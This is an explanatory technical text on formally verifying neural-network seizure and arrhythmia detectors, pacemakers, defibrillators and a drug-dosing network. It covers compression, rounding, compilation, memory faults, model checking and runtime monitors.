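Baninajjar and colleagues made compact versions of the seizure and arrhythmia networks from *VNN*. Each seizure network takes 2,048 numbers as input, or four seconds of EEG from two pairs of electrodes. Each arrhythmia network takes 320 numbers, or less than a second of ECG. The table gives the average accuracy across patients.

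| Version | Seizures | Arrhythmias |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 85.7% | 92.2% |
| Pruned | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| 16-bit integers | 81.6% | 91.9% |
| 8-bit integers | 80.9% | 91.8% |
| 4-bit integers | 85.1% | 90.9% |

The distilled networks had a single layer of 20 units. Their accuracy for arrhythmias was between 89.1% and 91.9%, depending on a training setting, but the distilled seizure networks reached only 73.5% at one setting. The 4-bit seizure networks did better than the 8-bit ones, so a manufacturer cannot assume that more bits make a safer detector and has to test the exact version it will install.

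Equal accuracy would not be enough either, because the compact network may still miss events that the original detects.

### Formal local implication

Baninajjar and colleagues therefore compare the two networks directly. For a region of signals around a recorded window, they try to prove that one network is correct wherever the other is. Showing that shrinking introduced no new errors there means proving that the compact network is correct wherever the original is. Neither network has to be robust, because the compact one may fail on signals that the original also gets wrong.

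Suppose the window contains an event. Each network computes a score a for "event" and a score b for "no event", then converts them into two probabilities in proportion to eᵃ and eᵇ. The output margin is the ratio of these probabilities:

π = p(event) / p(no event) = eᵃ⁻ᵇ

The network is right when π is at least 1. The relative margin compares the two networks on the same signal:

Π = π₁ / π₂

If network 1 gives the event a probability of 90% and network 2 gives it 80%, the output margins are 9 and 4, and the relative margin is 2.25. If Π is at least 1 for every signal in the region, network 1's margin is never smaller than network 2's, so network 1 correctly classifies every signal in the region that network 2 does.

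A linear program cannot minimise a ratio of exponentials, but taking the logarithm removes them:

ln Π = (a₁ − b₁) − (a₂ − b₂)

Taking logarithms turns the condition Π ≥ 1 into ln Π ≥ 0. The left side is now a difference of scores, each a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The tool searches for the lowest value of this difference when both networks receive the same signal and each measurement lies within δ of the recorded one.

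The tool bounds the ReLU units of both networks with straight lines, as in a robustness proof, to keep the problem linear. The minimum of this relaxed problem can be lower than the true minimum but never higher, so a minimum of zero or more proves the implication, while a negative minimum is inconclusive.

### Why the tool analyses both networks together

An engineer could instead bound each network's margin separately and subtract, which is valid but less precise. Suppose that for some input x between 0.5 and 1, a₂ − b₂ equals 2x and a₁ − b₁ equals 2x + 0.1. Analyzed separately, network 1's difference is at least 1.1 and network 2's is at most 2, which proves only that ln Π is at least −0.9. That bound combines x = 0.5 in network 1 with x = 1 in network 2. A joint analysis uses the same x in both networks, so the 2x terms cancel and ln Π is always 0.1.

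Baninajjar and colleagues compared joint and separate analysis on networks that classify handwritten digits. At δ = 0.001, joint analysis narrowed the range of possible values of ln Π by 98.7% for quantised networks and 93.3% for pruned ones, but by only 32.8% for distilled ones. A distilled network has different layers from the original, so less cancels in the joint analysis. For pruned networks at δ = 0.01, the average lower bound rose from −3.1, which is too low to prove anything, to 1.1.

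### Results for seizures and arrhythmias

The medical tests used only windows that the networks had classified correctly, with values of δ up to 0.002 for seizures and 0.4 for arrhythmias. A manufacturer needs to prove that the pruned or quantised network is right wherever the original is. For both kinds of event, Baninajjar and colleagues could usually prove this less often than the reverse, that the original is right wherever the smaller network is. The gap was smaller for networks made sparse with the *VNN* method. For distilled arrhythmia networks, they could prove the property a manufacturer needs more often than the reverse.

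The test itself may explain part of this pattern, because it compares margins, which depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling both of a network's scores doubles the logarithm of its margin without changing any of its decisions. A compact network with large scores therefore passes more easily, while one with small scores can fail even if it makes the same decisions as the original. In the digit experiments at δ = 0.001, the logarithmic margins of the distilled networks were on average 18 to 19 larger than those of the originals, and those of the pruned networks were about 1.9 smaller.

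Baninajjar and colleagues note that their method can also test plain implication. The tool then minimises a₁ − b₁ alone, over the signals that network 2 classifies correctly. This is the better test for a medical device, because patients depend on the decision and a smaller margin does not harm them by itself.

Like a robustness proof, a proof of implication covers only signals within δ of the chosen windows, and it does not help where the original network misses the event. The number of proofs also fell as δ grew, either because the networks diverged or because the bounds became looser, and the published counts do not show which.

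### Rounding on the chip

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in the common 32-bit format because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. If the chip subtracts before adding the 1, the answer is 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute different scores from the same network.

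Such differences cannot stop the alarm if the margin is wide enough. In the two-input network used earlier to illustrate robustness proofs, the score was at least 0.2 for every window within δ = 0.1, and the alarm sounds when the score is above 0. If the chip's arithmetic changes the score by at most 0.05, the score is still at least 0.15, so the alarm sounds. If the error can reach 0.25, the score could fall to −0.05, and the proof no longer rules out a miss.

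A network with two outputs needs twice the allowance, because one score may be too low and the other too high. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) states this as a theorem for pruning. If no output of the pruned network differs from the original's by more than E anywhere in the region, a proved margin above 2E in the pruned network guarantees a positive margin in the original. The same argument shows that a margin above 2E in the original guarantees a positive margin in the pruned network.

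Many verification tools assume that a network computes without rounding errors, which *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) calls unrealistic for real computers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used these errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers.

How often this matters in practice depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified tool that bounds how steeply a network's scores can change. On three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false proofs only for changes to the input between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the test images found none at the sizes of change used in practice.

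With 16-bit arithmetic, false proofs appeared for input changes between about 0.0004 and 0.009. The seizure experiments used δ up to 0.002, so rounding might matter for an implant that computes with 16 bits. The comparison is rough because images and EEGs have different scales. Also, Murray measures the total change to an input, while δ limits the change to each measurement separately.

Rounding is much more dangerous if someone chooses the weights to exploit it. Murray altered networks to amplify rounding errors. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but up to 7.9% of the proofs for test images were false for image changes of ordinary size. Szász and colleagues used networks that behave differently on particular hardware to mislead every verifier they tested. This is a risk mainly for manufacturers that buy a trained network rather than train their own.

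To account for rounding error, Murray adds a proved limit on it to the margin that the tool requires. The check still takes milliseconds per input, and the larger margin ruled out few proofs on four of the five kinds of data he tested. A proof assistant checked the theorems behind the method, but the Python program that applies them is unverified.

Low-power chips often avoid the problem by using fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every value as an integer multiple of a fixed step. Szász and colleagues point out that its rounding error has a known limit. Integer sums are also the same in any order if they stay within the chip's range.

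### Bounding the quantisation error

Quantisation rounds much more coarsely. The device divides a value by a step size, rounds the result to the nearest integer and clamps it to the range that the available bits can represent. With 8 bits and a step of 0.01, the range runs from −1.28 to 1.27. A value of 0.304 becomes 0.30, and a value of 2 becomes 1.27. Rounding changes a value by at most half a step, but clamping can change the largest values by any amount. A very large ST shift could therefore have the same value as a moderate one after clamping.

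Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, calculate a guaranteed limit on how far a quantised network's output can differ from the original's for any input in a given region. This limit can serve as the E in the margin argument. Their method represents the possible values in each layer as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape that records how different values depend on the same inputs, and it handles rounding and clamping in a single step.

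They tested it on aircraft collision-warning networks with five inputs. For the smallest input regions, the more precise version gave error limits 70% to 85% narrower than those from an earlier method, but for larger regions the earlier method was better. A simpler version was about 300 times faster than the earlier method but gave looser limits. An ECG window has hundreds of inputs, so these results do not show that the limits would be narrow enough for a heart monitor.

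The alternative is to verify the quantised network itself, with its integers and rounding. The proof then applies to the arithmetic on the device and needs no allowance for error. Exact methods exist, but Debbas and colleagues describe them as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

### From the network to machine code

Before a network reaches the device, software exports it to an exchange format, rearranges its operations and translates it into code. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that occur during these steps, such as padding the edges of the input differently, confusing the order of the data or preparing the signal differently. After such an error, the network still runs and produces plausible scores, but the proof describes a different calculation from the one the device performs.

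TorchLean defines the network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and uses that definition both to run the network and to verify it. George and colleagues mark the fast routines for graphics processors as outside the proof.

Embedded software is often written in C, and general-purpose tools can look for proofs about C programs. In principle, these tools suit this task well because they follow the chip's arithmetic exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what they can find. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, should never decrease as its input grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when an input of 15 increases by about 0.000003.

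Manino and colleagues ran eight tools on 912 verification problems with known answers, allowing 900 seconds of computing time for each problem. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% wrongly, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones, all reporting faults that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous error. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, solved 162 problems and gave no wrong answers.

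Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about a single layer, but fewer than 10% in every group that involved whole networks. Networks with 64 to 512 units were at the limit of what the tools could handle. The arrhythmia networks described above probably have several hundred units, and the seizure networks have more. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

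For now, a manufacturer can use these tools on individual layers and on the code around the network, for example to show that no calculation exceeds the range of its integers. Verification of the step from C to machine code is more advanced. CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program specifies, so any mistake in the C program carries over. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI coding agents have since moved CompCert to Lean in six weeks.

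### Comparing the compiled network with the original

When engineers cannot prove that the two versions of the network agree, they can run both on the same inputs and count disagreements. A short test is weak evidence that they agree. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ProCerDCL* that if the versions disagree on 1% of inputs, a test of 100 random inputs will show no disagreement 37% of the time. Their method draws randomly disturbed copies of an input until it can accept or reject a stated limit on the disagreement rate, or runs out of attempts.

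With a limit of one in 1,000, the method accepted 817 of 840 combinations of input and compiler, rejected four and reached no verdict on 19. The median verdict took 13,312 comparisons. The tests used image classifiers on graphics processors, but the method needs only the two sets of decisions, so it would also work for a detector on a small chip.

Li and colleagues also introduced faults deliberately. Changing the weights of one layer by 2% altered none of 1,000 predictions on undisturbed test images, but it raised the rate of disagreement on disturbed ones by half. That rate was still below one in 1,000, so their check did not reject the altered version either. The check did reject a version with a real compiler bug, for all 30 inputs tested. That bug changed 52 of 10,000 predictions on undisturbed images and about 6.5% on disturbed ones.

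A limit of one in 1,000 may be too generous for continuous monitoring. A detector that classifies 21,600 windows a day could disagree with the verified version about 22 times a day if patients' signals behaved like the disturbed images. Most real windows are probably further from the alarm threshold, so the actual number should be lower. For a network that uses only integers, engineers can set a stricter test by requiring the chip to reproduce every score of a reference program exactly. Any mismatch then reveals an error, even if the decision is the same.

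### Faults in memory

Radiation, a low supply voltage or a worn memory cell can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose a weight of 0.05 is stored as the 8-bit integer 5, where each step represents 0.01. Flipping the lowest bit changes the integer to 4, so the weight becomes 0.04. Flipping the highest bit, which carries the sign, changes the integer to −123, so the weight becomes −1.23. In 32-bit floating-point format, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits.

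*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier work in which flipping one of a weight's most significant bits made a network's output nearly random. A robustness proof does not rule out this failure, because it covers changes to the signal and assumes that the weights are intact.

Engineers can test every possible single-bit flip in a network's weights on recorded windows. A network with 10,000 8-bit weights has 80,000 possible flips, so testing each one on 1,000 windows takes 80 million runs, which is feasible on an ordinary computer for a network this small. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) applies formal verification to the same problem, which could extend the result to inputs that were not recorded.

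The device also needs to detect faults while it is running. It can store a checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights, and recalculate it at intervals. A suitable checksum changes if any single bit flips. If the device checks once an hour, a damaged network can run for up to an hour before the fault is detected. A checksum of the weights does not detect faults in the circuits that do the calculation, so the device can also run the network on a stored event window and check the score. Both checks use energy, and a therapy device has to schedule them so that they do not delay event detection.

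### Checking an update

An update changes the weights, so the manufacturer has to repeat the proofs and tests for the new version, whether or not a regulator has approved the change in advance. Some of the earlier work may be reusable. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries to reuse parts of the proof for an original network when verifying its compact version. This worked better after quantisation than after pruning, probably because quantisation left more of the ReLU units in the same on or off state. The method was still slow overall.

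Robustness results alone can hide a difference between versions. Baninajjar and colleagues compared two digit-reading networks, one trained to resist stronger attacks than the other. Both were provably robust on every test image at δ = 0.001. For 42% of images at the same δ, the tool could prove that the more strongly trained network was right wherever the other was, but it could prove the reverse for only 20%. At δ = 0.04, the more strongly trained network was still robust on 87% of images and the other on 29%.

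For an update to a detector, network 1 is the new version, network 2 is the old version, and the regions surround recorded events. These proofs can be chained. If the second version is right wherever the first is, and the third is right wherever the second is, then the third is right wherever the first is, for the same region. This no longer holds if the manufacturer tolerates small losses, because four updates that each reduce a margin by 0.05 can use up a margin of 0.2. The manufacturer can prevent this by comparing each update with the first verified version as well as the previous one.

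A network retrained from scratch may have very different weights even if it makes similar decisions. In that case little cancels in the joint analysis, so many results will be inconclusive. Engineers can still run both versions on every stored event and have a cardiologist or neurologist examine each event that only the old version detects. The comparison should include the filters and the alarm threshold, since raising the threshold without changing the network can also make the device miss events.

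Finally, the device has to install the version that the engineers checked. The manufacturer can sign the file digitally, and the device can reject any file whose signature does not match. However, a matching signature does not show that the file is compatible with the device's other software. For example, if the new network is built for a signal in millivolts and the old filter supplies microvolts, every input value will be 1,000 times too large. Engineers therefore need to test the complete installed software on recorded signals before they release it.

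## Verifying the alarm logic, the therapy and the fallback around the network

When the network recognises an event, the patient still depends on other software to act on it. That software counts positive windows, runs timers, chooses between pacing and a shock, and sends the alarm. Programmers write this software by hand as explicit states and rules, so it is much easier to verify than the network.

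### Model checking a pacemaker

Much of the research on verifying implants goes back to Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007), which sets out the requirements for an earlier generation of the company's pacemakers. The company released it for academic use only and does not claim that it is safe to use for any product. SQRL, a software research group at McMaster University in Canada, made it the basis of a public contest. According to SQRL's *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*, entrants could submit anything from a formal list of requirements to complete software for a specified chip.

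The most basic requirement is that the pacemaker delivers a pace if the ventricle does not beat within a set interval. With an interval of 1,000 milliseconds, this keeps the heart at 60 beats a minute or more, provided that every pace makes the muscle contract:

□( time since the last ventricular beat or pace ≤ 1,000 ms )

Model checking is an automatic way to prove such a property. Engineers describe the device as a set of states and the possible steps between them. The tool starts from the initial state and follows every step until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the steps that led there as a counterexample. If it finishes without reaching one, the property holds for every sequence of heartbeats.

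A small example shows why this is feasible. Suppose time advances in steps of 100 milliseconds and the pacemaker stores only the number of steps since the last beat. At each step, a heartbeat resets the count to 0; otherwise the count rises by 1. When the count reaches 10, the pacemaker paces and the count returns to 0. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so there are up to 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of heartbeats, too many to test. But the count has only eleven possible values. The tool checks what follows each value, with and without a heartbeat, and finds that the count never reaches 11. This proves the property for an unlimited time.

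A real pacemaker runs several timers at once, and its clocks are not limited to steps of 100 milliseconds. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues therefore modelled a pacemaker with timed automata, which are state diagrams with continuous clocks. The modelled pacemaker has five timers and electrodes in the atrium and the ventricle (an upper and a lower chamber of the heart). The tool they used, UPPAAL, groups clock values that lead to the same behaviour, so the number of cases stays finite. UPPAAL proved that the gap between ventricular beats never exceeds 1,000 milliseconds, and that the pacemaker always waits at least 400 milliseconds after a ventricular beat before pacing the ventricle.

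These proofs apply to one setting of the timers. Doctors adjust the settings for each patient, and Jiang and colleagues considered it infeasible to check every combination. Engineers could repeat the check for the values a doctor chooses, or limit the doctor to combinations that have passed.

Sharma's *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) covered more of the specification. He wrote ten properties as 18 formulas and checked them in the pacemaker's operating modes with another tool, SPIN. He then translated the model into C using 16 rules and argued on paper that the translation preserves the properties. The clock in his model advances once per round of the program, so engineers would still have to show that each round takes the right amount of time on the chip.

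Such models are tiny compared with the software in a product. In *Safety-critical Medical Device Development using the UPP2SF Model Translation Tool*, Pajic, Jiang and colleagues put an implantable pacemaker's software at more than 80,000 lines. Their tool converts a verified UPPAAL model into a diagram from which commercial software generates C code. This removes manual programming errors, but only for the part of the device that the model describes.

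All these properties also concern the beats that the pacemaker senses. If the pacemaker mistakes a signal from the chest muscles for a heartbeat, it restarts its timer and withholds the pace. The properties still hold, even if the heart is not beating. Similarly, a model checker can prove what a device does for every possible sequence of network outputs, but not that the outputs are correct.

### A new feature that broke a proved property

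A pacemaker that treats a slow heart rhythm can also cause a fast one. In some patients the atria beat too fast while the ventricles follow only some of the beats, which keeps the pulse at a tolerable rate. A pacemaker designed to keep the ventricles in step with the atria can drive them too fast. Jiang and colleagues modelled a heart whose ventricles would beat every 500 to 800 milliseconds on their own. Using UPPAAL, they found that the pacemaker could keep the gap between ventricular beats at 400 milliseconds or less indefinitely, a rate of at least 150 beats a minute.

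Manufacturers deal with this by mode switching. After a sustained run of fast atrial beats, the pacemaker stops following the atrium until the atrium slows down. Jiang and colleagues added Boston Scientific's version of this feature to their model and repeated the two basic checks. The model still met the upper rate limit but violated the lower one.

The fault occurs when the pacemaker switches back to its normal mode. While it ignores the atrium, the next ventricular pace is due 1,000 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat. In the normal mode, it is due 150 milliseconds after the last atrial beat. If an atrial beat triggers the switch 950 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat, the pace comes at 1,100 milliseconds instead of 1,000. In the worst case the gap is just under 1,150 milliseconds, or about 52 beats a minute instead of 60.

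One gap of this length would rarely harm a patient, but a tester could easily miss the fault because it appears only when the switch falls within a particular 150 milliseconds of the cycle. The new feature, meant to prevent fast rhythms, broke the guarantee against slow ones. After an update, engineers therefore have to prove again even properties that seem unrelated to the change.

### Defibrillators and a model of the heart

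Jiang and colleagues used closed-loop verification, which checks a device together with a model of the patient so that each can react to the other. Their heart model can be very simple because a pacemaker relies mainly on the timing of heartbeats. An ICD also compares the shapes of beats, so a heart model for verifying one has to produce a realistic electrogram.

*Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Abbas, Jang and colleagues, 2015) models the heart muscle as a flat square grid of cells. Each cell charges under the influence of its neighbours. Once its voltage passes a threshold, the voltage jumps, stays high for a while and falls again, so a wave of activity crosses the grid. The electrogram is a weighted sum of the rates at which all the cells' voltages change, and each cell's weight depends on its distance from the two electrodes.

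The ICD model processes this signal in two stages. The first stage counts a beat when the signal exceeds a threshold. After each beat, the threshold starts at three quarters of the latest peak and falls to a fixed minimum. If a peak measures 8 millivolts, the threshold starts at 6. The device never counts waves smaller than the minimum, so it can miss ventricular fibrillation.

The second stage decides whether a fast rhythm is dangerous. Abbas and colleagues modelled three rules that are common in commercial ICDs:

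- The first looks for three short intervals between beats in a row.
- The second compares eight points on each beat with a stored normal beat. If at least three of the last ten beats are similar enough, it classifies the rhythm as one that starts above the ventricles, and the ICD withholds treatment.
- The third calculates how much the intervals vary, because atrial fibrillation is usually irregular and ventricular tachycardia usually regular.

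The second rule could miss a ventricular tachycardia in which three beats out of ten look normal. A model checker would ideally find every such case, or prove that the other rules catch it.

The combined model has infinitely many states, because voltages vary continuously. Abbas and colleagues proved that these states fall into a finite number of groups, within which all states behave alike with respect to the properties being checked. A model checker would therefore need to examine only these groups to determine whether the ICD can miss a tachycardia, treat it late or give an unnecessary shock. The proof relies on the ICD always reaching a decision within a limited time, on the order of 30 seconds. The model stops at that decision, so it does not cover whether the shock works.

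The groups could not yet be calculated, because doing so requires the exact set of states that the model can reach, and the equations contain exponential functions for which no general decision procedure is known. Abbas and colleagues showed that slightly larger sets, which existing tools can compute, also lead to a finite number of groups. A proof that uses these larger sets is valid, but a counterexample may be impossible in the exact model. Abbas and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not run a model checker on the ICD. The computation would be very demanding, because even a grid of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 voltages that influence one another.

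A trial of about 2,000 patients, published in 2012, compared ICDs from two manufacturers and showed the need for better checks. Abbas's slides, *Closing the Loop for Medical CPS*, reproduce its table of treated episodes. With Boston Scientific's Vitality 2, 62% of the treated episodes were not dangerous ventricular rhythms. The slides give 54% for the Medtronic devices, but this seems to be a mistake. The table lists 1,055 of 1,950 Medtronic episodes as ventricular, which is 54%, so 46% were treated unnecessarily. These figures do not include episodes that the devices missed.

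Abbas also describes using heart models for simulation rather than proof. Researchers fit many models to electrograms labelled by experts, then run each manufacturer's algorithm on these simulated patients to estimate how often it delivers unnecessary therapy. This costs much less than a device trial, which he estimates takes four to six years and costs 10 to 20 million dollars. However, the accuracy of the results is limited by the recordings used to fit the models.

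### Pacemakers that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Komp used it to train a single-electrode pacemaker. He converted the formal requirements into a state machine that tracks the time since the last beat and rewards each correct action. The simulated heart produced beats at random moments, so the program had to learn when to pace and when to wait.

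Komp tried five versions with increasingly fine time steps. In the first four, the steps ranged from 167 down to about 71 milliseconds at 60 beats a minute, and the trained pacemaker met the specification with probability 1. In the fifth, the steps were about 63 milliseconds, and the probability was 0. The program learned a separate value for every state, and the number of states had grown from 120 to 4,360. Commercial pacemakers time events to within a few milliseconds, which would require far more states.

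In *Show, Don't Tell*, Komp, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) replaced the written requirements for a two-electrode pacemaker with examples. They simulated 11,000 recordings of a pacemaker at work, 5,000 correct and 6,000 with an error. They trained a neural network to recognise the errors, then used its classifications as rewards for training the pacemaker. An existing pacemaker model labelled the recordings, a task clinicians would do in practice. They also assumed that filters had already removed all noise, so the pacemaker received a clean marker for every beat.

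In Komp's tests, the trained pacemaker made no errors in 2 million simulated steps. If errors occur at random, this result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 1.5 errors per million steps, or about one a day with steps of 100 milliseconds. Komp also recorded which action the pacemaker took in each state, drew the result as a state diagram and found it correct on inspection. A model checker could check a diagram this small like any hand-written design, but the diagram contains only the states that came up in the simulation.

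Komp sees little point in training a program to copy a controller that engineers can derive directly from the specification. He proposes using learning only where it improves on such a controller, and adding a shield, a small program that blocks unsafe actions. His example is a heart that drops every third ventricular beat. A standard pacemaker supplies the missing beat, but later than the heart would have, which feels irregular. The learned program is trained to time that beat better. The shield lets it pace only within the upper and lower rate limits, and the standard pacemaker takes over if the program waits too long.

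In simulation, the learned program's paces came about three time steps later than the patient's own beats would have. A badly trained program might pace at a worse moment, but it could not break the rate limits. Engineers can prove this from the shield and the standard pacemaker, without analysing the learned program.

A detector can have the same protection. For example, a hand-written rule could always raise the alarm for a sustained, very fast ventricular rhythm, and the network could add alarms but never cancel this one. The guarantee covers only rhythms that the rule describes and whose beats the device counts correctly.

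### A proof about the drug level in a patient's body

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* includes a drug-dosing study proving that the neural network itself behaves safely, instead of relying on a shield to limit what it can do. The study then links that result to a proof about the patient. The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic, from the drug level in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The goal is to show that the drug level never exceeds a safe limit.

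The researchers used Marabou to prove a property of the network, then used Rocq, a proof assistant, to check that any network with this property keeps the patient's drug level safe. The Rocq proof relies only on that property, so it remains valid if a manufacturer retrains the network and proves the property again.

A standard equation gives the drug level at time t after a single dose D:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

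Here V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The drug level rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) and then falls.

The network has to satisfy one condition:

current level + peak level from the new dose ≤ safe limit

If the limit is 40 units and the current level is 15, the new dose may add at most 25 units at its peak. The amounts left from earlier doses are all falling, so together they never exceed their level at the moment of the new dose. The new dose adds no more than its own peak, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again. The proof therefore covers any number of doses, whereas tools that calculate the behaviour of the network and body together rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps.

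The proof makes several assumptions about the patient:

- The body acts as a single container of blood, with known and constant rates of absorption and elimination.
- Doses are far enough apart for the level from each one to have peaked before the next.
- The patient's data lie within stated ranges, including an age of 18 to 89, a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a weight of at most 100 kg.

The proof does not cover a patient who weighs 110 kg. It also does not cover a patient whose kidneys begin to fail during treatment, because the body then eliminates vancomycin more slowly than the equation assumes. A device could check age and weight before each dose, but a change in the elimination rate would show up only in later blood tests.

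Rocq also accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so an error in Marabou would undermine the proof. The theorem rules out overdoses but not undertreatment, which is the equivalent of a miss here. A network that always output a dose of zero would satisfy the theorem while leaving the infection untreated.

### Whether an incomplete model invalidates the proof

A common objection to such proofs is that no model of a heart or brain is complete. Baumeister and colleagues argue that because knowledge of the body is incomplete, proof in advance is not achievable for medical devices. The seriousness of this objection depends on the property being proved.

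A pacemaker's timing can be verified without a complete model of the heart. The model in Jiang and colleagues' basic checks leaves out physiology and lets the heart beat at any moment, so it includes everything a real heart could do and much that no heart does. This makes the proof more general, because a property that holds for the model holds for every patient, as long as the device senses beats correctly.

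More general heart models also produce more misleading counterexamples. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) makes this point about several published heart models and advises engineers to confirm every problem on a more detailed model. According to Abbas's slides, the most general model covers the most heart conditions but also produces the most counterexamples that are impossible or hard to interpret. In his scheme, a physician decides whether a counterexample could occur in a patient.

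The objection is much stronger for missed events. A model in which the heart beats at random has no concept of tachycardia, so engineers cannot use it to state that the device treats every tachycardia. They need a model that links the disease to the signal. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues write in *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement* that the biggest challenge is making a model detailed enough to express medical requirements and general enough to cover every possible input. The grid of cells used for the ICD is detailed enough to produce a tachycardia. But a proof based on it would cover only the tachycardias that the grid can generate, and a scar that conducts in an unusual way might produce another kind. Seizures are harder still, since even specialists struggle to describe their patterns precisely.

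Baumeister and colleagues' own example, the Therac-25, also shows how much a proof can achieve without any model of the body. The software in this radiation therapy machine failed when experienced operators entered commands quickly. The machine gave several patients severe overdoses, and three died. Baumeister and colleagues believe that formally verifying the control software could have prevented this.

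### Monitoring the device during use

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks during use whether stated conditions hold and reacts when they do not. This avoids having to predict what a patient's body will do. Baumeister and colleagues take the idea from aviation, where engineers also struggle to certify learned software. The monitor reads the signals and the main software's decisions but does not need information about how the software makes those decisions. If a condition fails, the device can switch to a simpler, verified controller that performs less well.

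Their framework can turn a written specification into a circuit on a programmable chip, and the German Aerospace Center has used it on drones. They give a simplified example for medical devices but no tests on patient data. They argue that the framework could run in an implant because it uses little memory and energy.

Unlike a proof, a monitor reacts only after something has gone wrong, and it can check only conditions that a small program can evaluate. The table lists four such conditions that matter for a detector.

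| Problem | Check during use | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable signal | Electrode contact, flat or clipped signal | Notify the wearer after a set time |
| Missed deadline | A hardware timer that the software must reset after each window | Restart the processor |
| Undelivered alarm | Acknowledgement from the receiver | Sound an alarm beside the patient |
| Unfamiliar signal | Comparison with the training data | Use a fallback detector |

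The hardware timer has to be separate from the processor it monitors, because frozen software cannot report its own failure. Restarting the processor can also delay detection. If a restart takes two seconds and erases the count of positive windows, the device has to start detecting an event in progress from the beginning. Engineers can include restarts in a model check to find the longest delay that restarts can cause.

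Waiting for an acknowledgement reveals a broken connection only when there is an alarm to send. To find it sooner, the device can send regular status messages and the receiver can raise an alert when they stop. If a monitor sends one every 15 minutes and the receiver raises an alert after two are missed, a broken connection goes unnoticed for at most about 30 minutes. If the connection breaks once a month, that is less than 0.1% of the time, provided that someone repairs it promptly after the alert. Status messages that included the number of transmissions left would also have warned patients and doctors before iRhythm's patches reached their limit.

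A monitor for missed events is much harder to build. The neurostimulator monitor that Baumeister and colleagues sketch can correctly report a missed seizure only if it can recognise seizures itself. A program that reliably identified every seizure the detector missed would be a better detector, so the manufacturer should use it in place of the original.

### Recognising unfamiliar signals

A neural network gives every window a score, even one unlike anything in its training data. Komp warns that a learned controller may act unsafely in conditions that were absent from its training. A monitor that detected such conditions could signal the device not to rely on the network.

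Distrusting windows whose score is close to the threshold misses some of the strangest inputs, because the network can give them scores far from it. The two-input network used earlier to explain robustness proofs gives the window (0.6, 0.2) a value of s = 0.4, which corresponds to a score of 0.60. If a loose electrode makes the signal ten times as large, the window becomes (6, 2), which no heart could produce. Then h₁ is 4, h₂ is 7.5 and s is 11.2, which corresponds to a score of 0.99999.

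This happens in larger ReLU networks too. As a signal grows in one direction, the network's units eventually stop switching on or off. From then on s changes linearly, and unless its slope is zero, the score approaches 0 or 1. If it approaches 0, the network assigns almost no probability to an event.

Other methods compare the window with the training data directly. A monitor can record the normal range of features such as amplitude, heart rate and noise, and flag windows outside it. For example, if the training signals have an average amplitude of 1 millivolt with a standard deviation of 0.3, it might flag any window above 2.2 millivolts. Engineers can also train a second network to compress and rebuild familiar signals, and flag windows that it rebuilds badly. Both methods can overlook an unfamiliar signal that is ordinary in the respects they measure.

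The strictest test would accept a window only if it lies within δ of a recorded window for which a tool has proved robustness. Its classification would then be guaranteed. But most new heartbeats lie outside these small neighbourhoods, so the monitor would reject almost every window.

How well such monitors work on real ECGs and EEGs must be measured, and Baumeister and colleagues argue for runtime monitoring without giving detection rates. Komp's results do not help either, because his pacemakers received markers for beats, not the raw signal. A manufacturer can test its own monitor by leaving one type of rhythm, or all recordings from one hospital, out of development and then counting how many of the held-out windows the monitor flags.

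The manufacturer also has to count how many familiar windows the monitor flags by mistake. As with false alarms, an error rate of 1% per four-second window would mean more than 200 mistaken flags a day. The test covers only the kinds of unfamiliar signal that the engineers thought to leave out.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would not catch every miss. An ST shift slightly too small for the network to recognise may look ordinary, in which case the monitor would not flag it.

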